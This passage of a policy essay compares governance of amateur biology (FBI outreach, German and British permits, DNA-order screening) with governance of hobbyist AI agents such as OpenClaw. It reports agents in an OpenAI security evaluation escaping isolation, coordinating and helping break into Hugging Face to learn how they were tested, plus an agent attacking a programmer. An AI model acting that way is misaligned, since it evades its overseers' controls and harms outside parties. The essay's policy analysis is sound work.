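A drop in false alarms would have been easier to demonstrate. The FBI could have counted how often police rang a coordinator about a home lab, and how many of those calls ended without a search. It could also have asked labs each year whether they knew their coordinator's name. I think the programme did reduce false alarms, because Donahue's account of how it would do so is plausible and the FBI had badly mishandled the Kurtz case without it. But we can't compare community labs before and after the friendly approach began, because it was already under way when the first ones opened. The raids that Mehlman and colleagues mention, in 2004 and 2008, were on people's basements.

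Palmer pointed out that the relationship had not yet faced a "triggering event", such as an outbreak that people suspected biologists of causing, or biologists discovering that the FBI had watched them too closely. Her caution is notable because she was sympathetic to the programme and directed a fellowship scheme that the FBI had supported. Trust built over pizza and plane tickets might not survive the arrest of a lab member who turned out to be innocent.

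### What is left of the programme

The directorate's work continues. The Department of Justice still lists a Weapons of Mass Destruction Program in the FBI's budget request for the 2027 fiscal year. The biological unit now also covers chemicals and is still in touch with universities. The FBI's *Academic Biosecurity Tentative Agenda* (2023) lists sessions on insider threats, cyber security and synthetic biology for a one-day workshop that December, but none on amateurs.

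The FBI's contact with community labs has become much harder to see. In March 2019, Edward You was still discussing how biohackers could stay on good terms with the police, on the Future Grind podcast episode *Bio and the FBI with Supervisory Special Agent Edward You*. He has since left the FBI, and the programme had relied heavily on him as an agent with laboratory experience. The conferences that brought the labs together had apparently stopped years earlier.

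Coordinators may also have less time. In June 2025, WYSU (2025), an Ohio public radio station, carried a report that the FBI was moving staff to immigration work. Two former senior officials warned that this took agents and analysts away from jobs such as counter-terrorism. An FBI spokesman would not discuss individual staffing decisions and said that the immigration work overlapped with the bureau's mission. The report did not mention the coordinators, so it is unclear whether the FBI reassigned any of them. A small lab that has not heard from its coordinator for years could call the number it has on file to check, preferably before an emergency such as a break-in.

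## What happened where amateur biology was licensed or its supplies controlled?

An amateur who wants to alter a gene in Germany or Britain needs a registered laboratory. Amateur biology continued in both countries, though the requirement probably steered most German groups towards projects that need no registration, such as growing mushrooms. The United States adopted a few rules on products, with little visible effect. Companies that sell DNA refuse orders from home addresses, so some amateurs give a business name. Nobody has shown that any of these measures prevented an injury, largely because amateur biologists have injured so few people anywhere.

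### Permits for places

Germany's Genetic Engineering Act dates from 1990, long before the first DIYbio meeting. According to *Gentechnik mit Biologiebaukästen*, a leaflet from Lower Saxony's state inspectorate (Gewerbeaufsicht Niedersachsen), the act applies to any mail-order biology kit that contains genetically modified organisms or lets the buyer make them. Hobbyists must do the work in a suitable laboratory that the authorities have registered and monitor, under a project leader who knows the subject. Anyone who does it elsewhere risks a fine of up to €50,000. Releasing modified organisms carries up to three years in prison or, as Regierungspräsidien Baden-Württemberg's *Biologiebaukästen* adds, a fine.

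English-language accounts tend to confuse the two offences. Gizmodo wrote in 2017 that any enthusiast who did genetic engineering outside a licensed facility might face three years in prison, and *Do-it-yourself biology*, a policy brief by Kolodziejczyk and Malone, made the same mistake. According to the German states, someone who makes bacteria glow in her kitchen and then destroys them risks a fine but not prison.

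Strictly speaking, a beginners' lab doesn't need a licence. The University of Freiburg's *Gentechnikkurs Freiburg 2022* (2022), a set of course slides, shows that an operator starting work at the lowest safety level only has to notify the authorities, and can then add projects at that level without further paperwork. Starting work at level 2 requires a fuller registration, and the operator can choose to apply for a permit. The forms can still be demanding. Kallfaß (2022), in *Sicherheit in der Gentechnik*, lists details that officials may want, including staff numbers and training, measures against accidents, and plans for waste and waste water.

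A lone hobbyist cannot easily provide the required staff. Germany's consumer protection office, the BVL, told Gizmodo that a laboratory needs a project manager with a qualification such as a master's degree in science, and a commissioner for biological safety with similar credentials. The office conceded that an individual would find this virtually impossible, which made genetic engineering "rather unattractive for individuals". A community lab with a few trained biologists among its members should be able to meet these requirements.

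The BVL reminded the public of the law in January 2017, after officials met to discuss the cheap kits appearing in online shops. It had never used the law to bring criminal charges against a biohacker, though it said it might. Up to then, the law had therefore affected amateurs through its requirements and their fear of the penalties.

According to the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), Rüdiger Trojok, the biohacker who compared the FBI's approach to the Stasi, regularly phoned government officials to check whether particular techniques were legal when he had a home laboratory in Berlin. In 2017 he ran a week-long public event in Munich about the gene-editing method CRISPR and bought an American kit for the event. He knew from the kit's description "that it was legal to own it, but not to use it".

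Britain also regulates the premises. Rules from 2014 require anyone who works with genetically modified organisms to use a specialised laboratory registered with the Health and Safety Executive as a "GM centre". In 2022, the two community labs with this status were in London and Cambridge. One British organiser told Eireiner that no policy had been a barrier to the lab, and praised the official guidance as far more detailed than anything in the United States. Yet the same person called the barriers to biotechnology "very, very, very high", because nobody could start at home as some Americans do. Both opinions can be true, because the rules are manageable for a lab that has already registered but daunting for someone with no premises to register.

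Gizmodo reported that the Irish government gave approval in 2012 to Cathal Garvey, who had dropped out of a PhD. His case suggests that a permit system need not exclude people who work alone, although Germany's nearly does.

### What the permits changed

Permits do not seem to have been the main thing holding amateur labs back. In 2022 Germany, despite its permit requirements, had spaces in Munich, Dortmund, Berlin and Potsdam, and a busy network of online groups. Canada, the most permissive of the three countries that Eireiner studied, had well-established labs in Vancouver and Victoria but had lost its space in Montreal. Britain had the fewest labs. Its decline since a peak around 2016 and 2017 did not follow any change in the law. Organisers blamed money troubles and the pandemic, and some thought the craze had passed. A lab in Manchester gave up biology because other opportunities came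 along.

An earlier count also shows that Europe's stricter rules did not stop people from forming amateur biology groups. Kolodziejczyk and Malone cite 2017 figures of at least 55 groups in Europe and 50 in the United States. The figures don't rule out some effect, since Europe has more people and a group that meets in a pub counts as much as one with a laboratory.

The permits had a clearer effect on what people did. Eireiner (2025) reports in *Envisioning grassroots science* that most German community labs work at the lowest safety level and avoid genetic modification altogether. Members grow plant proteins, develop packaging from biological materials and monitor the environment. Canadians sometimes told her that European law was stifling, but few of the Germans agreed. One German said that genetic modification was a small area and that "there is so much more that you can do than just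 engineering bacteria".

Some of this contentment probably comes from selection. Germans who mainly wanted to edit genes had good reason to take a university job, move abroad or choose another hobby, and any who did would no longer have been among the country's amateur biologists. Many of the Germans who remained were also environmental activists, and might have preferred working with mushrooms to modifying bacteria under any law.

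The rules may also have kept some work out of shared labs. A German organiser told Eireiner that "a lot of activity happens at home", and that anyone who tries to create a proper space soon faces "thousands of regulatory requirements" that cost too much to meet. Groups used basements, gardens and co-working spaces instead. The law was meant to bring genetic engineering under supervision, but people who work in their own basements have nobody experienced beside them. This matters less if they are only growing mushrooms, which is legal at home and unlikely to hurt anyone.

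### Why the comparison cannot show less harm

Germany's amateurs have a clean record, but so do the Americans who work without permits. *Stellungnahme zur Regulation der Gentechnik* (2026), a position paper from DECHEMA, a German society for chemical engineering and biotechnology, states that more than four decades of genetic engineering have produced no documented accident directly related to it in any level 1 laboratory in the world. DECHEMA was arguing for lighter rules, so it had reason to stress this. If it is right, even university and company labs, which do far more of this work than amateurs, have had no such accident, so permits for amateurs may have had none to prevent.

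The amateur scene is also too small to reveal a modest difference in accidents between countries. ITAS (2015), a German institute that assesses new technologies, described the circle of participants in Europe as easy to survey and reported that experts also thought their technical abilities were limited. With two registered community labs in Britain and a handful of spaces in Germany, a single accident in either country would look like a large difference but could easily be bad luck. Without incident reports, a higher number of accidents in one country might also go unnoticed.

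Permits do give authorities information, however. When a lab operator notifies the German authorities, the authorities learn where the lab is and who is responsible for it. The United States has no equivalent. Todd Kuiken, who helped run the 2013 survey of amateurs and has often defended them, told Gizmodo that he believed American community labs were safe but that the country had no way to check. He did not think evaluating them was uncalled for.

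### Rules on products

The best example of officials finding a real hazard in amateur biology is a contaminated gene-editing kit from The Odin, Josiah Zayner's company. German authorities reported the contamination in March 2017, two months after the BVL's reminder. The kit was supposed to contain a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*, but according to Gewerbeaufsicht Niedersachsen, some batches also contained bacteria that can cause disease, some of them resistant to several antibiotics. In Germany, merely keeping such a kit without permission is an offence under the law on infectious diseases.

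ECDC's *Risk related to the use of ‘do-it-yourself' CRISPR-associated gene engineering kit* (2017), an assessment by the European Union's disease control agency, judged the risk of infection to be low for healthy users. Germany responded by restricting imports of the kit. The agency first wrote that Germany had prohibited them, then corrected this in *Risk related to the use of CRISPR-associated gene engineering kit* (2017). A buyer who followed every instruction or held a licence would have been just as exposed as a careless one, so somebody had to test the kit's contents.

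American regulators turned their attention to product sales after people began injecting themselves on camera. In 2017 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, published a statement called "Information About Self-Administration of Gene Therapy". As Mehlman and colleagues explain, the FDA asserted that selling gene therapies for self-administration, or kits for making them, is illegal without the agency's permission to test the product on people or to market it.

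The statement covered sales, and an amateur who makes a treatment and injects himself has not sold anything. The FDA also has no authority over a treatment made without any ingredients from interstate commerce, or over instructions that aren't tied to a product. Its inspectors can enter a commercial factory but might need a warrant for a private house. Mehlman and colleagues doubted that the agency could afford to police thousands of home experimenters, and found that by 2023 it had not pursued any individual amateur. Aaron Traywick still injected himself on stage the February after the statement came out. The warning may have discouraged companies from selling such treatments, but nobody has measured this.

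California went further in 2019, at least on paper, when its legislature voted unanimously to ban the sale of gene therapy kits unless the package warns that the kit is not for self-administration. State senator Ling Ling Chang introduced the bill in response to Zayner's attempt to edit his own muscle genes. According to an MIT Technology Review article cited by Mehlman and colleagues, no product on sale at the time fitted the law's definition of a kit. A seller whose product did fit could comply by printing a label. Zayner, whose company sold gene-editing materials, would have learned little from such a warning.

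Rules written for companies can also treat similar amateur products very differently. In 2013, a Californian group promised its backers glowing plants, and it planned to send out seeds, as well as kits for making the plants at home. It would make the seeds with a gene gun, which shoots DNA into plant cells, while the kits relied on *Agrobacterium*, a microbe that infects plants and carries genes into them. American rules covered plants engineered with known plant pests, and *Agrobacterium* counted as one. Grushkin and colleagues pointed out that the seeds therefore escaped oversight and people could sow them anywhere in the country, while anyone who received a kit might need a permit from the Department of Agriculture. Yet the seeds were easier to release into the environment, since a backer only had to plant them.

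### Who may buy DNA

Supply control grew out of the work of a professional biologist, Eckard Wimmer, who rebuilt the poliovirus in 2002 from genetic material he had ordered online. Companies that make DNA to order have since started comparing requested sequences with those of known dangerous organisms and checking who is placing the order.

The second check affects hobbyists most. After American health and security officials asked suppliers to screen their customers, members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, agreed to ship only to "valid business locations". They refuse home addresses and post office boxes. According to Mehlman and colleagues, amateurs told researchers that some of them give a company name instead and that the suppliers don't verify it.

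A hobbyist who invents a company name can get past a DNA company's check on customers, but the company can still check the sequence and refuse the order if it recognises the sequence as dangerous. When the hobbyist orders a harmless gene, the deception mainly shows that the address rule inconveniences people who pose little risk.

Suppliers have not always done so. In 2024 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that 36 of the 38 suppliers they tested had shipped fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. The sales were legal, and turning fragments into a working virus takes far more skill than most amateurs have. But the result suggests that poor sequence screening was a bigger problem at the time than hobbyists who invented companies.

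The American government has tried to make screening less voluntary. In 2024 the White House's science office published a framework that would require researchers with federal grants to buy from suppliers that screen their orders. In May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace it. Amateurs seldom have federal grants, so the requirement would affect them only if suppliers that screened orders to keep their university customers also screened everyone else's.

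Mehlman and colleagues suggest a more direct approach, in which the government would make suppliers verify business addresses, inspect them and punish wilful or negligent failures. They also mention a proposal by the bioethicist Arthur Caplan and colleagues for an international clearinghouse. All sellers of genetic sequences would have to register with it, monitor their orders, and make sure buyers of risky material had suitable training and facilities. Both plans put the burden on a limited number of companies, which are easier for officials to find than thousands of hobbyists.

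A British case suggests that supply controls can help a community lab. Members told Eireiner that their lab stocked reagents they could not normally have ordered to a home address because of safety and security rules. This gave anyone who wanted those reagents a reason to join the lab, where they would work beside other people and under its rules. This incentive only works for people who live near a lab, and by 2022 few people in Britain did.

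### Radio, rockets and drones

Other hobbies that can endanger or annoy strangers combine legal limits with a good deal of self-government. The table shows the US arrangements as Mehlman and colleagues described them in 2023.

| Hobby | Legal limits | What hobbyists do themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur radio | Operators need a licence, under the oversight of the Federal Communications Commission | Licensed volunteers prepare the questions and run the written examinations |
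| Model rocketry | Federal limit on altitude and controls on propellants | Two national associations write safety codes, offer insurance, lobby and sue regulators |
| Recreational drones | Registration above 0.55 pounds ($5), special certification above 55 pounds, restrictions near airports | Clubs represent members, and one offers liability insurance |
| Home brewing | No sales, and at most 100 gallons a year per adult or 200 per household | A national association represents brewers and offers insurance |

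All four hobbies have some outside oversight, but the legal limits are mostly simple. A drone's owner can weigh it to see whether she has to register it, and a brewer can count gallons. Biologists can use biosafety levels in a similar way for familiar organisms, but they have no equally simple test for a new combination of genes.

Amateur radio is the closest model for a licence that a community could run. Mehlman and colleagues suggest that people might need a licence to buy certain reagents, and that a consortium of community labs could issue it. Some labs already do part of this work. SoundBio, for example, certifies before a project starts that members can use their materials. A licence would also let hobbyists order supplies in their own names, which they want. But the labs are short of qualified volunteers, and examiners might need insurance, the cost of which reportedly closed the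 movement's free advice service.

In rocketry, hobbyists' own standards can become law. The National Association of Rocketry and the Tripoli Rocketry Association both belong to the National Fire Protection Association, a private body that writes model fire codes. State and local governments adopt its codes for rocket launches, sometimes with changes, so the hobbyists have a say in rules that bind people who never joined a club. Community biology has a safety handbook that could serve as a starting point, but it has no comparable way to turn the handbook into law.

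Enforcement would also be harder in biology. Other people can hear an unlicensed radio operator and see a rocket or a drone, but they can't see a dish of modified yeast in somebody's refrigerator. An inspector would depend on suppliers' records, tips or the amateur's own social media posts.

### Would licensing drive amateurs underground?

Some people close to the movement support binding rules. The Harvard geneticist George Church, for whom DIYbio's co-founder Jason Bobe once worked, proposed licensing DIY synthetic biologists, according to Grushkin and colleagues. Church thinks amateurs could become highly capable, and has estimated that a person with molecular biology skills could probably make heritable changes to human genes in a biohacker space for under $2,000. Thomas Landrain, who later ran the online platform JOGL, argued with colleagues that the movement still needed an "above all,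 *binding*" way to deal with safety.

Kolodziejczyk and Malone doubt that either Germany's law or self-government would work well, so they propose something in between. Amateurs would first check their own projects against agreed standards and then ask an official body for approval, with a lighter review for simple work. As one reason, they cite a student team that tried in 2016 to build a gene drive, a genetic change designed to spread through a wild population. The attempt failed, and iGEM, the competition the team had entered, tightened its safety policy. But the student behind the project said the controversy had only made him keener to continue, which shows that criticism does not deter everyone.

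Grushkin and colleagues set out the opposing argument that many amateurs would rather work in secret than comply with licensing, which would multiply the risks. Mehlman and colleagues consider avoiding this the most important benefit of letting the community govern itself. They also object that an outright ban might violate constitutional protections for speech and scientific inquiry, and would burden professional researchers who want to work with amateurs.

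Germany is the obvious place to test the prediction about secrecy, because home genetic engineering has been illegal there for as long as the movement has existed. A little of the German evidence fits. In 2017 the biohacker Bruno Lederer told Gizmodo that he expected the law to stop his research eventually. He was hoping for loopholes, and thought it a shame that he would "have to do illegal things in order to do independent research", but he didn't say he had broken the law. Some German and British amateurs also avoided discussing home experiments with Eireiner, while Canadians chatted about theirs. Those who avoided the subject may have had something to hide or been unsure what was legal.

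Other Germans were open with the authorities. Trojok phoned officials to ask what he was allowed to do. Eireiner's German interviewees mostly approved of their country's strict rules, and several asked her whom in government they should contact. As far as anyone can tell, they avoided genetic modification rather than doing it secretly. But her interviews may have missed people who broke the law, since someone who illegally edits bacteria in a cellar is unlikely to turn up at a workshop and agree to be recorded. The lack of criminal charges by early 2017 doesn't show that everyone complied either, since officials may have found no offences because there were none or because they had no way of looking.

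Some amateurs also work in secret where they need no licence. Mehlman and colleagues describe some American experimenters as highly covert. The best-documented evasion in amateur biology is inventing company names, which amateurs do in response to a voluntary policy of private firms. People can also avoid a rule by going abroad. At a conference in Las Vegas in 2019, Zayner suggested that experimenters working with patients might consider countries with less government oversight.

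This is weak evidence for a large underground, but decent evidence that people work around rules they cannot satisfy. In Germany, a hobbyist who lives near a registered lab can join it. One who lives 100 miles from the nearest lab and has no master's degree can obey the law only by giving up genetic engineering, and so is the most tempted to ignore it. An approval like the one Garvey obtained in Ireland, or an examination like the one radio amateurs take, would give such people a legal option. The argument that licensing causes secrecy is therefore stronger against Germany's requirements than against licences in general.

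Kit sellers could help settle the question. They know roughly how many gene-editing kits they have sent to private addresses in Germany, and the authorities know which addresses have a registered laboratory. Some of the other buyers will have left the kit unused, as the law requires, but probably not all of them.

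## Does what kept community biology safe also hold for software agents?

People who want to govern agent builders the way North America governed amateur biologists are arguing by analogy. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Amateur biology has caused little harm.
2. Soft governance, meaning norms, shared infrastructure and outreach, was a main reason.
3. Building agents resembles amateur biology in the respects that mattered.
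4. Soft governance will therefore be enough for amateurs' agents.

No published study appears to have tested this argument directly, for instance by giving similar advice to amateurs in both fields and comparing what they did with it. The evidence on its individual premises mostly counts against it. Software agents lack most of the conditions that limited harm in community biology, although software has some safety advantages that biology lacks.

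Amateur biology has probably caused little harm. Labs didn't publish their accidents, so a few infections may have gone unreported, but a serious outbreak would have been hard to hide.

The evidence that soft governance kept community biology safe is much weaker. Nobody has shown that the codes of ethics changed an experiment, and the FBI could not name a threat that its outreach had uncovered. The measure most likely to have helped is the rule in most community labs that members work only with harmless organisms. But if amateurs' limited ability explains most of the good safety record, we can't infer from it how soft governance would work on people with more ability.

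Even if the argument's premise is doubtful, its conclusion could still be true, and agent builders may respond to advice better than biologists did. But anyone who expects that needs evidence about agents, starting with whether building them as a hobby is similar to community biology.

### Eight conditions compared

| What limited harm in community biology | The counterpart for agents | Does the condition hold? |
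|---|---|---|
| Hands-on skill takes weeks or months to learn | The framework and model supply most of the skill | No |
| Experiments need physical materials | An agent needs a computer and access to a model | Only where a company hosts the model |
| Many people work beside others | Most agents run in private homes | No |
| Organisers knew much of a small community | Nobody knows who most of the owners are | No |
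| Biologists grade organisms by hazard | An agent's hazard changes with its permissions | Partly |
| The experimenter is usually present | Agents work while their owners sleep | Only if the owner requires approvals |
| A typical accident stays in the room | A typical accident can reach strangers, but rarely injures anyone | Partly |
| Repeating an experiment takes skill | Anyone can copy a file exactly | No |

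Beginners in biology can't do much damage until they have learned to handle tiny volumes of liquid and keep a culture alive. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* describes how amateurs in Manchester tested a home-made PCR machine against two others and struggled most with loading the samples using a micropipette, a hand-held tool for measuring droplets. The more experienced members said the technique had taken them weeks to learn. Slow learning is also a safeguard, because people who need weeks of practice often get it near somebody who can teach them safe habits. By contrast, the owner of an OpenClaw agent can give it a credit card on the first evening, before learning anything about security.

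Attacking computers has also required skill, and a recent trial suggests that AI had not removed this barrier by late 2025. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave AI tools to half of their 157 participants and asked everyone to carry out simulated attacks. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds, but most of the trial's estimates were too uncertain to rule out chance.

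The models in that trial, such as GPT-5, are now old. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes an internal security evaluation in July 2026 in which OpenAI ran about 1,200 agents. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a way to communicate and divided up the work. About 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation worked. No hobbyist had agents like these. But according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, open-weight models were only four to eight months behind the best closed ones in late 2025. If the gap stays that small, home users will soon have agents with similar abilities.

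Control over materials is the one condition that can be stronger for agents than for biology. A DNA company can refuse an order, but it can't see what the customer does with the DNA after it ships. An agent that runs on a hosted model needs a new response from the model company at every step, so the company can watch the work and stop it partway through. The maker of an open-weight model has no such control. The UK AI Security Institute notes that removing the model's guardrails takes few resources and that the maker can't repair weaknesses in copies other people hold.

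Owners of software agents have no real equivalent to working beside others in a community lab. OpenClaw enthusiasts meet in person, but their agents are at home during the meetings. People who contribute code to the project resemble lab members in that others review their work, but they are a tiny fraction of the owners.

The difference in size matters even more. In 2011 the leaders of most DIYbio groups could sit around one table. Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, looked for the equivalent institutions around OpenClaw, using a checklist of 64 social functions based on the work of the sociologist Talcott Parsons. He found at most 19% of them and concluded that there was "almost no active governance". The percentage is weak evidence because it depends on yes-or-no judgements about public documents, and community biology would probably also have scored badly in 2011. But the biologists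 could make up for missing institutions by knowing one another, which isn't possible among the several hundred thousand people around OpenClaw.

Norms also depend on people having one lasting identity. Someone whom Genspace turned away had to find another lab, and the next lab could ask Genspace why. Törnberg points out that operators can copy, replace or rename their agents, which weakens reputation and punishment. If an open-source project bans an agent, the owner can bring it back under a new name within minutes. Törnberg concludes that institutions must hold identifiable people or organisations responsible for agents and keep records of what the agents do. Amateurs are far from this arrangement. For example, MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a volunteer programmer, had an anonymous owner.

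Grading by hazard could work to some extent. An owner can ask which accounts an agent can reach and whether it can act without approval, and take more care with agents that have more access and autonomy. Persuading people to stay at the low-hazard end would be harder. The most important safety rule in community biology took away little of the fun, because a hobbyist who sticks to harmless bacteria can still make them glow. An agent without access to email, money or files is safe but of little use as an assistant. The permissions that make an agent useful also make it dangerous, so agent owners would have to give up much more under a rule like "biosafety level 1 only" than biologists did.

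Amateur biologists also leave their work unattended, since cultures grow overnight, but they have to come back to carry out the next step. An agent does that by itself. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu, 2026) describes agents that outlive their owners. The paper is partly fiction, built around an imaginary technical standard from 2035, but it draws on a real project called Spore.fun, in which agents hold their own cryptocurrency, pay for their own computing and create successors. Ordinary home agents are much easier to stop, because they fail when somebody unplugs the computer or the owner's credit card expires. Until then, an agent may keep sending messages after its owner has lost interest.

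Accidents with agents tend to reach more people than accidents in biology and do them less harm. Spilled harmless bacteria stay on the bench, while an agent with a contact list can bother hundreds of people before its owner notices. But the worst accident in biology would be an epidemic, and no home agent is known to have done comparable harm. Accidents in separate labs are mostly independent, whereas agents share frameworks, skills and models, so one bad update could cause the same accident in thousands of homes on the same day.

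Easy copying makes that problem worse. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* quotes a researcher who spent time with two teams in the iGEM student competition and found that standard genetic parts that worked in one lab often failed in another. A dangerous recipe therefore spreads slowly, because each new experimenter has to get it to work again. People who download a malicious skill don't have to do that work.

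### Is AI removing biology's own skill barrier?

If amateur biologists were safe because their abilities were limited, AI could remove that safeguard by making them more capable. They could then do more dangerous work than the people the 2011 codes were written for, and community biology's past safety record would be a poor guide even to its own future.

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in a real laboratory, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on five tasks without a teacher. Three tasks modelled the core steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and making a virus used in gene therapy. Both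 groups had the internet, and one also had the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off.

AI did not help people complete all three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI may have helped with single steps, particularly growing cells, which 68.8% managed with AI and 55.3% without it, though chance could explain the difference. Those with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video can show what careful handling looks like. The YouTube ratings fit Revill and Jefferson's argument, made more than a decade earlier in *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*, that information technology had already worn away some of biology's tacit knowledge.

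The trial was too small to show that AI makes no difference. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. With so few successes, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.62 times.

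A striking number of people also managed to grow human cells with only the internet for guidance. For that task at least, hands-on skill was a lower barrier than the experts had assumed. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, hourly pay and 39 four-hour sessions. An amateur working one three-hour evening a week would need a year to match those 156 hours.

A later analysis suggests that both bad advice and poor laboratory skill held people back. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the AI group's chats and notebooks for the DNA task. The original trial had recorded 56 people as requesting the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong pieces. Only 29 people used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Since 12 people produced the right DNA, the success rate at the bench may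 have been 12 out of 29, or 41%, instead of the 12 out of 56, or 21%, that had made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle.

If all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice and succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have finished the task, twice as many as did. That estimate is probably too high, because people who spotted the right pieces may also have been better in the lab. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle badly written questions better. A repeat of the trial with current models could well find a larger benefit.

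AI already helps a great deal with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them. The UK AI Security Institute found that AI multiplied a non-expert's odds of writing workable instructions for recovering a virus by 4.7. The Institute also reports that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, especially if they consult the model often, but it gives no figures. Hong and colleagues, however, found no clear link between how much people used AI and how well they grew cells.

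Machines may eventually take over the pipetting too. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes an AI model that wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which assembled DNA correctly, and another system whose robot arms grew cells about as well as people do. Few amateurs have such robots, and Chan and colleagues conclude that AI still helps mainly with digital tasks. Judgement is another obstacle. In *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a test by the company Gamow Labs, AI agents received records from 20 real research projects and had to decide what to do next. The best agents met only about 41% of the criteria, though one-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge.

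The barrier is therefore lower than when the first community labs opened, but it still exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a survey that accompanied the novice trial. Forecasters expected that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI. They had overestimated AI's benefit in the 2025 trial, so they may be wrong about this too. If they are roughly right, community labs will need to rely less on beginners being unable to do much and more on allowing only harmless organisms, which works even when members are skilled.

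### Where agents are easier to govern

Software can keep better records than people do. Even in a closely supervised trial, Rodriguez and colleagues had to search participants' notebooks to find out which pieces of DNA they had used. An agent framework can record every command and message automatically, so an owner or investigator could reconstruct an incident step by step. This advantage is partly lost at present because OpenClaw by default stores its logs where a restart will erase them.

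Developers can also repair software after people have installed it. When German authorities found dangerous bacteria in some of The Odin's gene-editing kits, nobody could send out a correction that made the kits safe. The developers of an agent framework can fix a flaw once and offer the fix to every owner the same day. Owners have to install it themselves unless they have automatic updates, which can reach even people who would never read a safety notice.

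An agent usually depends on accounts with other companies, which can suspend them. A mail provider can block an agent that sends spam without knowing who owns it, whether the model is hosted or runs at home. Biology has no similar control, because a culture in someone's refrigerator doesn't depend on an account that others can suspend. However, an agent's owner may be able to get around a suspension by opening another account.

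Software agents are also much easier to test. An owner can give an agent a mailbox full of invented messages, let it make mistakes and then delete everything. A biologist who wants to know whether an experiment is safe often has to do a version of it, which uses real materials and produces real waste. But an agent's test has to resemble the real task. Summer Yue's agent passed its trial in a small inbox and then failed in her real one.

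Open-source programmers have dealt with security flaws for decades. Someone who finds a flaw normally tells the developers privately, gives them time to fix it and then publishes the details so that others can learn from it. This openness works because a fix can be ready within days. Publishing a way to make a disease worse would be dangerous because a vaccine or treatment might take years. *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture*, an essay on the two fields' norms, describes it as unfortunate that people who work on biological risks cannot talk as freely as computer security experts, but considers their caution about right given their constraints.

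Agent builders could therefore adopt programmers' existing safety culture, which is better than the one amateur biologists had to invent. Many agent owners, however, have never written a program. They benefit when experts find and fix flaws in OpenClaw, but they don't learn from that culture to be cautious about connecting an agent to a bank account.

### What happens when the community grows

A simple calculation shows how much the size of the community matters. Suppose there are N builders, and each has a chance p of causing an incident in a given year. Soft governance reaches a share r of them and reduces their chance of an incident by a fraction e. Those it reaches will cause N × r × p × (1 − e) incidents on average, and the others will cause N × (1 − r) × p. Together that makes:

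Expected incidents = N × p × (1 − r × e)

The following numbers are invented, though 3,000 is close to the estimated size of the DIYbio community in 2013, and 300,000 is a cautious figure for agent owners. Suppose that p is 1% and that advice halves the risk for anyone it reaches (e is 50%). In the lower half of the table, people whom soft governance does not reach are three times as likely to cause an incident as those it reaches.

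| | 3,000 builders, 90% reached | 300,000 builders, 10% reached |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyone equally risky** | | |
| Incidents without soft governance | 30 | 3,000 |
| Incidents with it | 16.5 | 2,850 |
| Share prevented | 45% | 5% |
| **Unreached builders three times as risky** | | |
| Incidents without soft governance | 36 | 8,400 |
| Incidents with it | 22.5 | 8,250 |
| Share prevented | 38% | 2% |

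When everyone is equally risky, the large community has about 173 times as many incidents as the small one, mostly because it has 100 times as many people and partly because advice reaches a smaller share of them. In either community, advice prevents one incident a year for every 200 people it reaches, which amounts to 150 a year in the large community and 13.5 in the small one. An official who counted only the incidents prevented would call the larger programme a success, even though the public would hardly notice a difference.

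The lower half of the table is probably more realistic, because people who join a group, read a code or ask for advice tend to be careful already, and those who mean harm stay away. In the large community, the people soft governance doesn't reach cause 8,100 of the 8,400 incidents, so even advice that worked perfectly on everyone else could prevent only the other 300.

These are averages that give every incident equal weight. Because agents share software, incidents could come in bursts, with a bad skill affecting thousands of owners after a quiet year. An incident with an agent may also be no worse than a spammed address book, so 8,250 of them might do less damage than one serious infection.

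The most promising way to prevent more incidents is to reach people who never join anything. Suppose a safer default setting in the software reached 90% of the 300,000 owners but reduced their risk by only 20%. If all owners were equally risky, the setting would prevent 540 incidents a year, more than three times as many as the advice that halved the risk for one owner in ten.

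## Which norms, shared tools and outreach could work for agent builders?

Safer default settings are the most promising of the voluntary measures, because they also protect owners who never read a policy or ask for advice. Norms can work inside open-source projects, where a maintainer can refuse a contribution. Scanning has made the main skill registry cleaner, though scanners still miss dangerous skills. Agent builders still have no reliable way to trace an agent to its owner, and no service that gives quick advice and collects reports of near misses.

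### Rules a maintainer can enforce

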